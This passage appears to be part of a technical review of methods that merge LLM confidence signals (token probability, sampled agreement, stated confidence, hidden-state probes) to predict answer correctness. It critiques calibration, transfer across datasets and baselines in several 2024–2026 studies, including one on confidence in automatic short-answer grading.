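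### Calibration

The best ensemble had the lowest expected calibration error in 29 of the 32 settings, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.06. This helps anyone who needs probabilities, but the improvement comes mainly from fitting to graded answers rather than from combining the signals.

The weighted average is trained only for ranking, which leaves it poorly calibrated. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its calibration error was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.05 for the random forest. The share of samples that exactly matched the answer, which needs no training, had an error of 0.14. Chauhan and colleagues could have used the same graded answers to recalibrate the single scores, but they didn't. Recalibrating the best single score would make the comparison fairer and would probably shrink the ensemble's lead.

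The limit of 0.06 also depends on picking the best combiner each time. Logistic regression alone had an error of 0.10 on BigMath with GPT-4o.

### Transfer to a second dataset of the same kind

Chauhan and colleagues tested same-task transfer by pairing BigMath with OpenR1-Math, HotpotQA with SimpleQA, and rivers with mushrooms. They trained an ensemble on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other, in both directions. For code, they tested only one direction because one of the two code datasets was small. With four models, this gives 28 settings.

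The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Compared with an ensemble trained on the target dataset itself, it lost at most 0.03 AUROC, and in 13 settings it lost nothing. These are the three failures:

| Test data | Model | Transferred ensemble | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 |
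| Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The ensemble also failed to win in-domain in the first two settings, so the change of dataset can't be the main cause. The paper's conclusion attributes the failures mainly to signals that shift between datasets. The evidence seems to fit the paper's discussion section better, which describes the failures as within the confidence intervals and not clearly systematic.

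The baseline in this test is hard to beat because it is the best single score on the new dataset, which a user couldn't identify without graded answers. A more realistic baseline is the score that did best on the training dataset. In the published in-domain results for GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy was among the best single scores on OpenR1-Math, at 0.74. It also scored 0.74 on BigMath, but the average entropy of the token probabilities reached 0.85 there. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, CoCoA was the best single score on BigMath, at 0.82, but it scored 0.72 on OpenR1-Math, where another score reached 0.83. In both cases, the score chosen on the first dataset was 0.11 below the best one on the second. The transferred ensembles never fell more than 0.03 below the in-domain ones, which is good evidence that merging scores protects against choosing the wrong one.

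For the transfer tests, Chauhan and colleagues again picked the best of the four combiners in each setting, this time using results on the new dataset. A user could make a similar choice in-domain by cross-validation, but a user with no graded answers from the new dataset could not. The transfer results may therefore be more optimistic than the in-domain ones.

HotpotQA and SimpleQA are the most demanding pair to move between. Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities predicted correctness fairly well on HotpotQA, with AUROCs of about 0.73, but were nearly useless on SimpleQA, at 0.54. The measures of agreement did better on SimpleQA, with the best rising from 0.77 to 0.85. An ensemble that relied heavily on token probability would have done badly on SimpleQA. The trained ensemble had seven measures of agreement among its inputs, so it probably put enough weight on agreement, which still predicted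 correctness there.

Other evidence also suggests token probability is a risky input when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that fits confidence to the agreement between a model's answers instead of to grades. A version built on token probability was well calibrated in-domain but did worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred between maths datasets. The relationship between token probability and agreement appears to differ between datasets.

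Good ranking on a new dataset doesn't guarantee usable probabilities, because calibration suffers when the model's accuracy changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of HotpotQA right but only 31% of SimpleQA, and GPT-4o-mini got 89% and 8%. Chauhan and colleagues report low calibration errors, but only for in-domain tests, so these results don't measure calibration under such changes in accuracy.

They didn't test transfer from one model to another or across tasks, such as training on maths and testing on trivia. They warn that the losses across tasks could be much larger.

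### What each group of inputs contributes

Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on subsets of the scores, using the five short-answer datasets. One subset contained only the agreement measures and stated confidence, which a user can compute from text. Another contained only the six token-probability scores from a single answer. The AUROCs below are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

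| Inputs | Best single score | Best ensemble | Settings where the ensemble won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities only | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining the token-probability scores improves the prediction very little. They all summarize the same probabilities, so they tend to be wrong on the same answers.

The paper describes the text-only ensembles as nearly as effective as the full ones. They improve on their own inputs almost as reliably, but their AUROC is lower than the full ensemble's in 19 of 20 settings, by about 0.03 on average. That gap is as large as the full ensemble's lead over the best single score, so when token probabilities are available, the text-only ensemble is no better on average than the best single score, and it beats that score in only 10 of the 20 settings. The biggest loss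 was on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the AUROC fell from 0.902 to 0.785. P(True), the best single score there, requires token probabilities, so the text-only ensemble couldn't include it.

HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception. The text-only ensemble scored 0.857 there, and the full one scored 0.822. Extra inputs can do harm when a combiner has few errors to learn from, and the model got only about 70 of these 1,000 questions wrong. But the two results may not come from exactly the same data. The full set includes every text-only score, so its best single score should be at least as high, yet it is 0.818 in the full results and 0.828 in the text-only results. That discrepancy of 0.010 might explain part of the 0.035 difference between the ensembles.

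None of these experiments isolates the effect of stated confidence, because Chauhan and colleagues never removed it from the text-only group while keeping the agreement measures. On its own, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.62 over the 32 settings, compared with 0.70 for P(True), and it was never the best single score. A weak signal can still help if its errors differ from those of the other signals, as stated confidence did when Del and colleagues averaged it with agreement. But the gains from Chauhan and colleagues' ensemble could come entirely from its other inputs.

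### Training compared with a fixed formula

Chauhan and colleagues report that their ensembles consistently beat CoCoA, the formula that multiplies token probability and agreement. Average AUROC across the short-answer and code settings was 0.75 for CoCoA and 0.82 for the logistic regression ensemble. They also report that CoCoA was never the top scorer, but this holds only if the ranking includes the ensembles. Among the single scores, CoCoA came first for Gemini 2.5 Pro on both BigMath and HotpotQA.

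The formula they tested also differs from the original CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed. The original multiplies two uncertainties, while this version multiplies two confidences (the average token probability and the average similarity to the samples). This can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose one answer has a token probability of 0.5 and matches every sample, and another has 0.9 for both token probability and similarity. The original gives the first an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the second 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it ranks the first higher. The tested version gives them confidences of 0.5 and 0.81, so it ranks the second higher. The comparison therefore shows that training beats one simple product, but not how the original CoCoA would have done.

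### Nineteen signals and 100 graded answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, combined an even more varied set of signals. They used 19 signals for Llama 3 8B, including stated confidence, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, they had to leave out the probe and two other methods that read the model's internals. They used 100 graded answers to rescale the signals and fit the combiners.

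They scored the results with the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, so the numbers aren't comparable with AUROCs.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of standardized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
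| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Standardizing puts the signals on the same scale, so that those with the widest ranges don't dominate the average. But a plain average of the standardized signals still did worse than the best single signal on GSM8K, probably because too many of the 19 signals predicted poorly on mathematics. The linear model could give those signals less weight, and it did best in three of the four columns and tied in the other. Its gains of 0.03 to 0.04 are consistent with Chauhan and colleagues' finding that simple trained combiners can work with about 100 labels. The single decision tree did badly, whereas their random forests did well, presumably because averaging many trees cancels out much of the noise in each one.

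The Llama results are unusual because the combiner used a probe, agreement, token probability and stated confidence together. But they don't show how much the probe added. When Bakman and colleagues left out the probe and the other methods that need graded training data, combining the remaining signals still beat the best one alone.

All of the merging tests were in-domain, but Bakman and colleagues tested whether cut-offs for the individual signals transfer. They used one dataset to choose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share those cut-offs caught on TriviaQA. The table gives the average difference between the two shares for Llama, in percentage points.

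| Signal | Cut-offs from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Cut-offs from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, worked fairly well for most signals. Cut-offs from mathematics were much less reliable, except for semantic entropy. A combiner's weights, like a cut-off, depend on a given value of a signal meaning the same thing in the new domain. The results suggest that this is more likely to hold for semantic entropy than for stated confidence or P(True), at least in this model.

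### Merging when all the samples agree

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) focused on questions where semantic entropy is zero, meaning that all the sampled answers have the same meaning. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including financial questions and images of handwritten cheques. Zero-entropy questions accounted for between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset. On these questions, token-based uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones in six of the seven datasets, but 21% to 56% of the wrong answers still had lower token-based uncertainty than a typical right one.

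Two trained combiners were tested. "Gated" uses semantic entropy when the samples disagree and a logistic regression on token features when they all agree. "Stacked" uses one logistic regression for all questions, with both semantic entropy and the token features as inputs.

Stacked led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, CoCoA in 7 and a token-based score called TopK in 5. Gated led in only 3. One weakness of Gated is that it ranks entropies and probabilities in the same list, although they have different scales. For example, an answer given by nine of ten samples has an entropy of about 0.33, so Gated ranks it as safer than a unanimous answer that the classifier gives a 40% chance of being wrong.

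Stacked was consistent, with its best variant within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20 of the 26 comparisons, but this is a much weaker record than the 30 wins in 32 that Chauhan and colleagues report. Smaller training sets may be part of the reason. The datasets had 30 to 200 questions, which left Stacked at most 160 to train on, while Chauhan and colleagues used 700 for most short-answer tests. Pawar and colleagues also used CoCoA in its original form, a product of uncertainties that needs no training labels. The exact order of the methods means little, because on every dataset the leader's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one rival.

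The evidence for training was weakest on GPT-5.4, the most recent model, where methods without training labels led or tied on six of the seven datasets. However, the provider returned the probability of only one candidate per token for this model, so Stacked lacked much of the information it normally uses.

Some of what the classifiers learned may also be specific to a dataset. On SQuAD, where the right answer is a short phrase from a given passage, answer length was usually the feature that best separated wrong answers from right ones. A long answer is less suspicious when the question calls for a paragraph. Pawar and colleagues note that this pattern may reflect the task's format. They didn't test transfer, so it isn't known how much worse a combiner trained on SQuAD would do on questions with longer answers.

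## Grading student answers with several confidence signals and a dataset feature

Besides setting a combiner's weights, graded answers can show which kinds of answer get inconsistent marks, and a builder can give the combiner that information as an extra input. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, mark students' short science answers as correct or incorrect, and looked for a score that teachers could use to decide which marks to check.

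The answers come from SciEntsBank, a collection of about 10,000 student answers to 197 science questions. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example about separating salt from water. The reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt, and one student wrote "The water dried up and left the salt." Each answer has one of five human labels, including "partially correct". Cong and colleagues treated every label except "correct" as incorrect. The part of the dataset they used then had 1,917 correct answers and 2,645 incorrect ones, including 986 labelled "partially correct".

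### From three signals to one score

The model first graded each answer with very little randomness, and this grade was final. Cong and colleagues then collected three signals. For stated confidence, they asked the model for a probability between 0 and 1. For sampled agreement, they had it grade the answer five more times, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and took the share of these grades that matched the final one. The third signal was the probability of the label token divided by the total probability of both labels. The paper calls this "latent", but it is a form of token probability, and the experiment does not use the model's hidden states.

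The three signals measure the model's confidence in its grade, whether it marks the student's answer correct or incorrect. Cong and colleagues converted each signal into confidence that the answer is correct. A confidence of 0.9 stays at 0.9 if the model marked the answer correct and becomes 0.1 if it marked the answer incorrect.

The combiner was a random forest of 500 trees, the type that did best on average in Chauhan and colleagues' tests. Its inputs were the three signals and the length of the student's answer, and one version also used the dataset feature described below. Cong and colleagues trained it on a random 10% of the 4,562 answers (about 456) and tested it on the rest. They applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities, to the combiner's output and to each single signal, so the single signals also had a fair chance to be well calibrated.

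The forest learned to predict the human label of the student's answer, not whether the model's grade was right. In effect, it grades the answer again, using the model's judgments as input. If the model marks an answer correct and the forest gives it a 20% chance of being correct, the forest's prediction contradicts the grade rather than just lowering confidence in it.

### Measuring how mixed the labels are

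The dataset feature is meant to capture ambiguity in students' answers. Cong and colleagues argue that a short answer can be unclear or half right in a way that no better model could resolve, and that a model's own confidence signals mostly reflect its limits. They therefore looked for ambiguity in the human labels. If nearly identical answers got different marks, answers of that kind are probably hard to judge.

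They converted each of the 456 training answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar embeddings into clusters. For each cluster they computed the entropy of the human labels, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)) / log 2

Here p is the share of answers in the cluster that the human graders marked correct. Suppose a cluster contains ten answers about which of two minerals will scratch the other, and seven are marked correct. Then H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.88. H would be 0.47 with nine correct answers, 1 with five, and 0 with ten or none. A new answer gets the entropy of the cluster whose centre is nearest, so computing the feature doesn't require the new answer's label.

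The label-mixture feature uses almost the same formula as semantic entropy, but it measures how much human marks vary across similar answers from different students, not how much a model's own answers vary.

The estimates are rough when clusters are small. If 70% of a certain kind of answer is correct, four such answers will all have the same label about a quarter of the time, which makes the cluster look perfectly clear. The paper doesn't give the number of clusters, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

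### What each addition gained

The table gives the results on the test answers. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, across all bins, between a bin's average predicted probability and its observed rate.

| Score | Brier score | ECE | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Label-token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
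| Merged, without label mixture | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Merged, with label mixture | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Merging the model's own signals lowered the Brier score to 0.172, from 0.186 for agreement alone, but more than doubled ECE, from 0.029 to 0.066. The merged score separated correct from incorrect student answers better, but its probabilities were less accurate on average. The merged inputs also included answer length, so the improvement in Brier score may not come entirely from the model's signals. Adding the label-mixture feature lowered the Brier score by another 0.034, more than twice the gain from merging. It also reduced ECE to 0.044, which is still worse than agreement alone.

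Since 42% of the student answers are correct, predicting 0.42 every time would give a Brier score of 0.244. The model's grades are 70.4% accurate, so a calibrated score based only on the grade would get 0.208 or better. The confidence information in sampled agreement therefore improves the Brier score by only about 0.02.

Label-token probability did worse than the grade alone would have. Cong and colleagues suggest this is because the model has already settled on a grade by the time it writes the label. Their formula conditions the label only on the prompt, so another possible cause is that the signal reflects a snap judgement from a model that normally reasons before it grades.

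*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three signals separately on seven open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b. Among the raw scores, stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.166 across three datasets, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Cong and colleagues got the opposite order for stated confidence and agreement, probably in part because they calibrated the signals first. Raw agreement scores are easily overconfident, since 89.5% of those in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' tests were five out of five.

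Their results also suggest that merging gained so little because the individual signals were weak. On SciEntsBank, the three signals predicted whether a grade was right with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.59 for the smaller models (including gpt-oss-20b) and 0.55 to 0.66 for the larger ones. The best signal may also vary with the question. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of variation among repeated grades across 14 models, and found that the ranking of the measures depended more on the question than on the model or the prompting method.

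### Deferring 40% of the answers

With the label-mixture feature included, sending the least certain 40% of answers to a human raised accuracy from 0.704 on the full set to about 0.900 on the remaining answers. Of the 4,106 test answers, about 2,460 would remain, and roughly 250 of those would be wrong, compared with about 1,215 in the full set.

If 70.4% of all grades are right and 90% of those kept are right, then only about 41% of the deferred grades are right. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so reversing the deferred grades would make them more accurate. With an ordinary measure of doubt, accuracy on the deferred grades should fall no lower than about 50%. The forest seems to have also spotted grades that were probably wrong, which fits its role as a second grader.

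That is useful to a teacher, but someone with 456 human-graded answers could also train a simple grader directly on the text of the answers. Cong and colleagues didn't compare their method with this baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement, if any, depends on the model's confidence signals.

### Whether the feature measures ambiguity

Cong and colleagues attribute the gain to ambiguity. This assumes the model grades clear answers more accurately than ambiguous ones, which is plausible. But the feature could also help in a less general way, by revealing which label is common in a cluster.

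A cluster with seven correct answers out of ten has the same entropy as one with three, so entropy shouldn't reveal whether a cluster's answers are mostly correct. But clusters differ in size, so many will have distinctive entropy values. Seven correct answers out of ten give an entropy of 0.881, and four out of eleven give 0.946. A decision tree can split the data between these two values and learn that answers with the lower value are mostly correct and those with the higher value mostly incorrect. Every new answer assigned to a cluster gets that cluster's entropy value, so the forest could use it to look up the usual mark for similar answers. A logistic regression couldn't isolate individual values like this. Rerunning the experiment with logistic regression, or with entropy rounded to "low", "medium" and "high", would help to show which explanation is right.

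Mixed labels can also come from the embeddings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that embedding models often treat a sentence and its negation as close in meaning. In one example, a model scored the negated sentence as more similar to the original (0.94) than a true paraphrase was (0.82). "The harder mineral leaves a scratch" and "The harder mineral does not leave a scratch" could therefore end up in the same cluster with opposite labels, even though neither is hard to grade. Cao tested related embedding models but not the one Cong and colleagues used, so the size of the problem here is unknown.

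Research on ambiguous questions offers some evidence that ambiguity matters, but suggests a smaller effect. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, combined six uncertainty scores for Qwen3-14B and then added a prediction of whether each question was ambiguous. The prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.555 to at most 0.571 on AmbigQA, where many questions have several valid answers, and from 0.787 to 0.813 on TriviaQA. Replacing the prediction with the actual ambiguity labels gave at most 0.575 and 0.788, so imperfect detection of ambiguity doesn't explain why the gains were small. The gains may also be slightly inflated, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results.

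The exception was a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where the true ambiguity labels raised the ratio from 0.499 to 0.967. Both "yes" and "no" counted as right on the ambiguous questions, so the ambiguity label revealed that the model's answer would be marked right. A large gain from an ambiguity feature can therefore mean that the feature reveals the correctness label.

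### Why the result doesn't show transfer

Cong and colleagues' experiment is in-domain, although it uses the part of SciEntsBank called "unseen domains". Dzikovska and colleagues created that part by setting aside three complete science modules out of fifteen, so that a system trained on the other twelve would be tested on new topics. Cong and colleagues instead split this part at random by answer and took their 456 training answers from it. The labelled answers used for the forest and the clusters therefore covered the same topics as the test answers, and usually the same questions.

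The original 2013 competition shows how much that can matter on this dataset. Its systems are long out of date, but they were all trained on the twelve modules and then evaluated on three tests. The table gives weighted F1 scores on the five-label task, where higher is better.

| System | New answers to training questions | New questions on the same topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, second system | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
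| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Always the most common label | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.249 |

CoMeT was among the best systems on familiar questions, but on new topics it did no better than always choosing the most common label. SoftCardinality scored lower on familiar questions, but its score dropped much less on new topics. Learning what good answers to particular questions look like can help a lot in-domain but little elsewhere.

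The label-mixture feature can have the same problem. If a builder used clusters from a unit on minerals to grade answers from a unit on electricity, each new answer would still be assigned the entropy of its nearest cluster, however distant. To avoid this, the builder would need new graded answers for each set of questions, and the larger of the experiment's two gains depends on having them. The smaller gain, from the model's own signals, might carry over better, but Cong and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset.

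A school could collect the labels as it goes, since teachers grade the deferred answers anyway. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains on teachers' corrections and recalibrates after each round. Updating the clusters from deferred answers alone would bias them, because those are the hardest answers for the predictor, so a teacher would also need to grade a random sample of the accepted ones. Cut-offs may also need resetting. In *Scoring with Confidence?*, Bexte, Horbach and colleagues found that suitable confidence thresholds for older grading methods differed from one question to the next.

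Features that need no graded answers might transfer better. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 17 open-weight models, estimated how hard each student answer was to grade. Answers tended to be harder if they didn't follow logically from the reference answer (difficulty had a correlation of −0.30 with a measure of entailment) or if they were unlike other students' answers (0.21). The correlations were similar on Beetle, a dataset about electronics, at −0.26 and 0.21. Length was almost unrelated to difficulty on SciEntsBank, at −0.008. A teacher normally has a reference answer before any student responds, so a combiner could use the entailment measure on a new topic from the start. However, these correlations are modest, and the study didn't test whether such features improve a merged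 score.

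## Adding dataset-independent features to a hidden-state probe

Probes on hidden states often fail on a new kind of task because they have learned cues specific to their training data. A possible remedy is to add a few inputs that should mean the same thing on every dataset, such as the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

### An early merged predictor

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, trained random forests on hidden states and token probabilities from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. For written answers they used 20 token-probability features, ten for the question and the same ten for the answer:

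- the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the entropy of the model's next-token predictions
- the same four summaries of the negative log-probability of each token
- the average and standard deviation of the token probabilities

Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Unlike semantic entropy, it requires no extra samples. For multiple-choice questions, the five features were the probabilities of the four options, in descending order, and the entropy of those probabilities.

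Liu and colleagues took hidden states from a middle layer. They kept all the token features but cut the thousands of hidden-state values to the 300 that looked most useful on the training data. They then tested transfer between TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of questions about given passages. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test data | Model | Best single token score | Token features, transferred | Both, transferred | Both, in-domain |
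|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma 7B | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| CoQA | Gemma 7B | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.762 |
| CoQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.807 |
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

For Llama 2, whose token probabilities are poor predictors, the hidden states added 0.08 and 0.14 even after transfer. For the other two models, they added 0.013 to 0.032 in-domain but at most 0.011 after transfer, so the merged predictor did about as well as the best single token score, which needs no training.

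Transfer was easier within MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. When Liu and colleagues trained on one group of subjects and tested on the other, the merged predictor beat the token features alone in all six tests, by 0.008 to 0.053. But they didn't test hidden states alone, so their results don't show whether the token features helped a probe transfer.

### Thirty-six tests on new tasks

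Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, made that comparison. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and two datasets for each of three tasks:

| Task | Multiple choice | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | SQuAD |
| Common sense | SWAG | Winogrande |

Their probe was a random forest that took as input 4,096 hidden-state values from a middle layer at the last token of the answer. They then added what they call data-agnostic features. For multiple choice, these were the same five that Liu and colleagues used. For short answers, they were the average and maximum negative log-probability of the answer's tokens and the average and maximum entropy of the next-token predictions.

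All these features are forms of token probability. The experiment doesn't include sampled agreement or stated confidence, so it can't show whether they would help a probe on a new task.

The features differ between the two formats, so Ha and Vo tested transfer only within each format. They trained on each dataset and tested on the other two, then trained on two datasets together and tested on the third. Across both formats and two models, this gives 36 cross-task tests. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last two columns include only the tests with a single training dataset.

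| Model and format | Hidden states, in-domain | Hidden states, new task | Both, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.580 | 0.585 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| Llama 2, short answers | 0.790 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Mistral, short answers | 0.834 | 0.659 | 0.696 |

Adding the features raised AUROC in 32 of the 36 tests, but it made up only 3% to 30% of what the probe had lost by moving to a new task. (The paper gives no in-domain results for the merged probe.)

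The merged probe did best when transferred between factual questions and reading comprehension, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.83. The largest gain with a single training dataset was for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where the AUROC of a probe trained on SQuAD rose from 0.669 to 0.782. When either the training or the test dataset was about common sense, the average gain was about half as large, and the merged probe's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.68.

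Training on two datasets together gave an AUROC within 0.02 of the better single-dataset result. Someone who doesn't know which dataset will transfer better can therefore train on both and lose little.

Expected calibration error rose in 30 of the 36 tests, in one of them from 0.075 to 0.155. Ha and Vo treat these differences as negligible because the errors all stay below 0.2, but the increases would matter to someone who needs accurate probabilities.

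### The missing comparison with token probability

Ha and Vo compare the merged probe with hidden states alone, but not with the added features alone. This matters because token probability could be the best single signal on a new task. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 give a rough idea of how token probability might have performed. The entropy figures below come from a single untrained score.

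| Test data | Training data | Merged probe, Ha and Vo | Entropy alone, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.773 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.634 | 0.773 |
| MMLU | RACE | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| MMLU | SWAG | 0.522 | 0.693 |

The two papers used different prompts and grading rules, so the small gaps mean little, but the gaps of 0.14 and 0.17 are harder to dismiss. If entropy did about as well in Ha and Vo's setting, a user would have done much better with entropy alone than with the probe in two of these four cases, and almost as well in the other two. The merged probe would then resemble the earlier two-signal example, where merging improved on a failed probe but did worse than the signal that still worked.

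### Keeping fewer hidden-state values

In a second experiment, Ha and Vo kept only the 300 hidden-state values most strongly correlated with the grades. They also tried 20,480 values from five layers. They expected the added features to help most alongside 300 values and least alongside 20,480, because the added features should have more influence when there are fewer hidden-state values.

The gains in accuracy followed this order in 24 of the 36 tests. For Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, they did so in only 3 of 9.

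Ha and Vo computed SHAP values, which estimate how far each of the probe's inputs moves its prediction. For Mistral on MMLU, the average SHAP values of the five added features summed to 0.172 when the probe also received 300 hidden-state values, 0.050 with 4,096 and 0.011 with 20,480. The added features ranked at or near the top in all three versions, even though their combined influence fell roughly 16-fold.

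Selecting values this way can keep cues specific to the training dataset, because it keeps whatever correlates with the grades there. In one example, a Llama 2 probe trained on RACE and tested on MMLU using only hidden states had an accuracy of 0.6095 with all 4,096 values and 0.6105 with the best 300. The selection seems to have made the added features more influential without making the hidden states transfer better.

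### Whether underweighting explains the failures

Ha and Vo call their results inconclusive and think the main reason is that the probe sometimes gives the added features too little weight. They found this mostly in probes trained on common-sense questions. In the Llama 2 probe trained on SWAG, hidden-state values outranked the added features. In the Mistral probe trained on SWAG and both models' probes trained on Winogrande, some added features ranked near the top and others much lower.

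The explanation that the probe underweighted the added features fits only one of the four tests in which AUROC fell, all of which used Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In the other three, Ha and Vo trained the probe on MMLU, RACE or both and tested it on SWAG. The added features ranked at the top for MMLU and RACE, so the probe was probably relying on them when it did worse on SWAG. A more likely cause is that Llama 2's option probabilities contain little information about correctness on SWAG, or relate to it differently there. The explanation does fit the fourth test, in which the SWAG-trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.547 to 0.522 on MMLU. But the same underweighting didn't prevent that probe's AUROC from rising from 0.520 to 0.553 on RACE.

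Some of these changes may also be due to chance. When Ha and Vo added the features to the RACE-trained probe and tested it on SWAG, 403 correct verdicts became wrong and 359 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 44. When the SWAG-trained probe was tested on RACE, 916 verdicts changed, with a net gain of 30. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain or loss of about 30 would be typical. Ha and Vo don't explain why the features hurt in one direction and helped in the other, and the difference may be mostly noise.

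*Don't Blink* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a feature's relationship to correctness can change between datasets. It tested three models that answer questions about images, using entropy and how much each model attended to the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions, two of the models were significantly more likely to be wrong when their entropy was low and they attended little to the image. This pattern did not appear on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems. A rule that rejected otherwise accepted answers with the least attention to the image improved results in 6 of 18 transfers between datasets and worsened them in 12.

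Even entropy was only partly reliable. Wrong answers had higher average entropy over the full response in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but entropy over just the final answer showed no consistent pattern. A feature computed the same way on every dataset can still relate to correctness differently from one dataset to another.

### Why training neglects features that would transfer

Underweighting doesn't explain most of these failures, but it is a real problem with two causes. One is overfitting. Each branch of a decision tree splits the questions using whichever input best separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 50 training questions reach a branch. An input unrelated to correctness will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.14 with the grades, positive or negative. But among 4,096 independent inputs of this kind, the strongest chance correlation will be about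 0.5, so the tree would usually choose one of them over a useful entropy feature with a correlation of 0.35. Hidden-state values aren't independent, so the strongest chance correlation is probably lower, but it can still exceed the entropy feature's.

The forest's design can add to the problem. Liu and colleagues' forest draws a random sample of 45 inputs at each branch. With five added features among 4,101 inputs, only about 5% of these samples would include any of the five. The share would be 55% with 305 total inputs and 1% with 20,485. If Ha and Vo's forest also samples its inputs, the sampling alone could explain much of the change in SHAP values.

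Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes an extreme case. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through its layers four times. Kirin combined 24,576 hidden-state values with a handful of simple features, such as answer length and token probability, and compressed them all with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, without using the answers' grades. The simple features retained just 0.011% of the weight, so the merged probe scored about the same as the probe on hidden states alone.

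The other cause would remain even with unlimited training data. If a cue in the hidden states predicts correctness better than entropy does on the training dataset, a well-fitted probe should rely more on that cue. The probe can't learn from a single dataset that the cue will fail on other datasets.

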